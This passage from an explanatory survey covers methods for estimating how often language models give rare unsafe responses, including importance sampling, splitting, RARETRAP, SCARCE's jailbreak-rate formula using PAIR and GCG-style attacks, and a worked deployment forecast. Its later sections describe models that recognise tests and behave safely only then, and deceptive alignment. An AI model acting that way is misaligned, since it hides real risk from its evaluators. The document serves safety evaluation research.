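The predictions closely matched the results. But each request had 25 wordings split between the evaluation and deployment sets, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording. The experiment therefore tested predictions for new wordings, not new topics. The formula also gives zero probability to any risk higher than the highest one measured, so it can't replace the Gumbel tail in a much larger deployment.

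### Estimators that search over prompts

Other researchers instead remove the sampling noise by using greedy decoding, and estimate the probability that a randomly chosen prompt triggers the event. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard test for this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used models with one, two or four layers, and eight simple rules for generating random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The event was a particular token receiving the highest logit. For each rule and model, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

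Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, instead splits the internal activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would trigger the token. It relies on the two parts being independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

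The importance sampling methods were more accurate in these tests. Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't rely on search are worth developing, because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even though an input that causes them is almost impossible to find. For example, finding an input with a particular SHA-256 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) is infeasible, yet anyone can work out how likely that hash is by treating the output as random.

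*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies multilevel splitting, described in the previous section, to the same test. It records the activations just before the final output and fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them. It scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. At each level, it discards low-scoring activations, copies the others and moves the copies by small random steps that keep them plausible under the fitted distribution.

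Without any correction, importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's outputs using the known probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Splitting therefore usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while quadratic logit decomposition scored better when underestimates counted much more. Splitting can also count activations that no actual text would produce. Nobody has tested either method on large models or whole responses.

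RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only a model's responses. To make each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. It measures how long or repetitive each response is, keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme tenth, varies the numbers behind them and repeats. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated that 0.034% of prompts led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. This took 3,700 responses, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one that long. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%, and for ten open models with the same surrogate it ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

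These figures describe prompts that the procedure generated. Provider safety filters blocked 73% of those sent to Claude, so they clearly don't resemble normal traffic. The choice of surrogate also changed some estimates by nearly a factor of 60. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced excessively long responses to 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. The paper therefore presents the results as a controlled comparison of models, not as an estimate of how often users see the behavior.

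Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, include the users, though in a very simple way. They assume that a fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers and that the others cause no harm. The rate across all users is then

$$P(\text{jailbreak})\approx\eta\,P(\text{jailbreak}\mid\text{attacker}).$$

In one test, a model attacked Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns using PAIR, an automated method that revises its prompt after each reply. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so with one attacker per 1,000 users, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. SCARCE measures how far each response lies along the main direction of variation in a safety classifier's activations, rather than relying on a hand-made severity score. It uses splitting to estimate the probability that a response passes a threshold in that direction, then corrects for how well the threshold matches actual jailbreaks.

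The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the close agreement is partly luck. The correction also requires labeled jailbreaks from the same kind of attack, and an evaluator who has those could estimate the attackers' success rate by counting. The hardest quantity to estimate in the formula is $\eta$, the share of attackers. If the true share is three times the assumed one, the estimated rate will be a third of the true rate, even if SCARCE estimates everything else accurately.

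### When the assumptions fail

The expected number of unsafe responses is the number of prompts times their average risk, whether or not the prompts are independent. But dependence can bunch the failures together. If the patchy system receives 10 million unrelated prompts a day, it produces about 10 unsafe responses, give or take 3. If users instead copy prompts from one another, the same traffic might consist of 10,000 new prompts a day, each sent 1,000 times. On about 90% of days, none of them is dangerous and there are no unsafe responses. On most of the other days, one dangerous prompt causes about 100. The average is still 10 a day, but a week without unsafe responses is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the prompts were unrelated.

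The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small public trial, but they did not study what happens when usage changes. Wang and colleagues' experiments with SCARCE include one such change, from PAIR to attacks in the style of GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find text that defeats its safety training. The estimate was off by about 42% with the old correction and by 2.9% with a new one. A developer who kept using the old correction wouldn't notice the error without labeled examples of the new attack.

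Replacing the model can matter even more. The rewording experiment included a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. With identical wording, the estimated risk was $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and $1.4\times10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of more than four orders of magnitude. These models come from different families, and updating a single model may change the risk much less, but an evaluator has to measure the change to know. For a live service, Jones and colleagues propose continuously tracking the highest elicitation probabilities and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive.

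Users who don't get what they want often try again. If they repeat the same words, a small risk grows only in proportion to the number of attempts. Someone who sends the original xenophobia request to Llama-3.1-8B 26 times has about a 3 in a million chance of succeeding, compared with at least 28% for someone who sends the original and all 25 rewordings once each. Users who change their wording can therefore reach the riskiest prompts much faster than a random sample of traffic would suggest. The Gumbel forecasts treat each prompt as a random draw, so they don't account for people who learn from refusals.

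Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of test prompts and always answers those safely, the measured rate is a tenth of the real one. Drawing more responses to the same prompts can't reveal this, because the model can recognize those prompts each time. Test prompts based on real conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Quantifying Behavioral Tails describes one such system, OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often unwanted behavior occurs in realistic conversations but can't measure very rare behavior well.

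Wu and Hilton discuss the more troubling case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They suggest building a distribution of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might see in deployment, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output across all of it. Widening the distribution makes that probability smaller. If realistic deployment inputs make up one in a million of the distribution and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, the evaluator has to detect a probability of one in a billion. Current methods have estimated probabilities that small only for single tokens in tiny models. The definition of catastrophe also has to be strict enough that a model's output wouldn't meet it by accident on a strange input.

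### An estimate for an invented deployment

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is a request for something harmful. An evaluator draws 2,000 of these requests at random from the logs and estimates the risk of each by importance sampling, with a standard error of 30%.

| Risk of the request | Requests in the sample | Contribution to the average risk |
|---|---|---|
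| About 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,900 | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| About 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 0.85 in 100,000 |
| About 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| About 1 in 10 | 1 | 5 in 100,000 |

The average risk per request is about 7.3 in 100,000. With 10,000 harmful requests a day, the evaluator should expect 0.73 unsafe responses a day, or about 270 a year. One request out of 2,000 accounts for 68% of the total risk.

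The evaluator can find out which input matters most by varying each one over its 95% range while holding the others fixed. The sample contained one example of the riskiest kind of request, so the expected number in a sample of that size could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6.

| Uncertain input | Range | Expected unsafe responses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 9.5 to 10.5 million | 0.70 to 0.77 |
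| Measured risk of each request | About 40% either way | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Share of prompts that are harmful requests | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Number of requests with a 1 in 10 risk | 0.025 to 5.6 per 2,000 | 0.25 to 3.0 |

If the four errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 0.2 to 4 unsafe responses a day. Most of that range comes from differences between prompts. Measuring each request's risk perfectly would hardly narrow it, since the upper end would still be about 3.5. If the evaluator instead sampled 20,000 requests and found ten of the riskiest kind, the range would shrink to about 0.3 to 1.7, and the share of harmful requests would become the largest uncertainty.

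This range covers only the kinds of request that appeared in the sample. Another kind could make up as much as 0.15% of harmful requests and still have a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000. If the model failed on every request of that kind, this would add up to 15 unsafe responses a day. A fitted Gumbel tail can suggest whether such a kind is likely to exist, but only if the unseen requests follow the same pattern as the sampled ones.

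The 9.99 million ordinary prompts a day need a separate upper limit on risk. If the evaluator tests three million of them, with one response each, and finds nothing unsafe, the average risk per ordinary prompt could still be as high as one in a million. That would mean up to 10 unsafe responses a day, more than twice the top of the range for harmful requests. Lowering this limit to one unsafe response every ten days would require testing about 300 million ordinary prompts without a failure, which is about a month of the chatbot's traffic.
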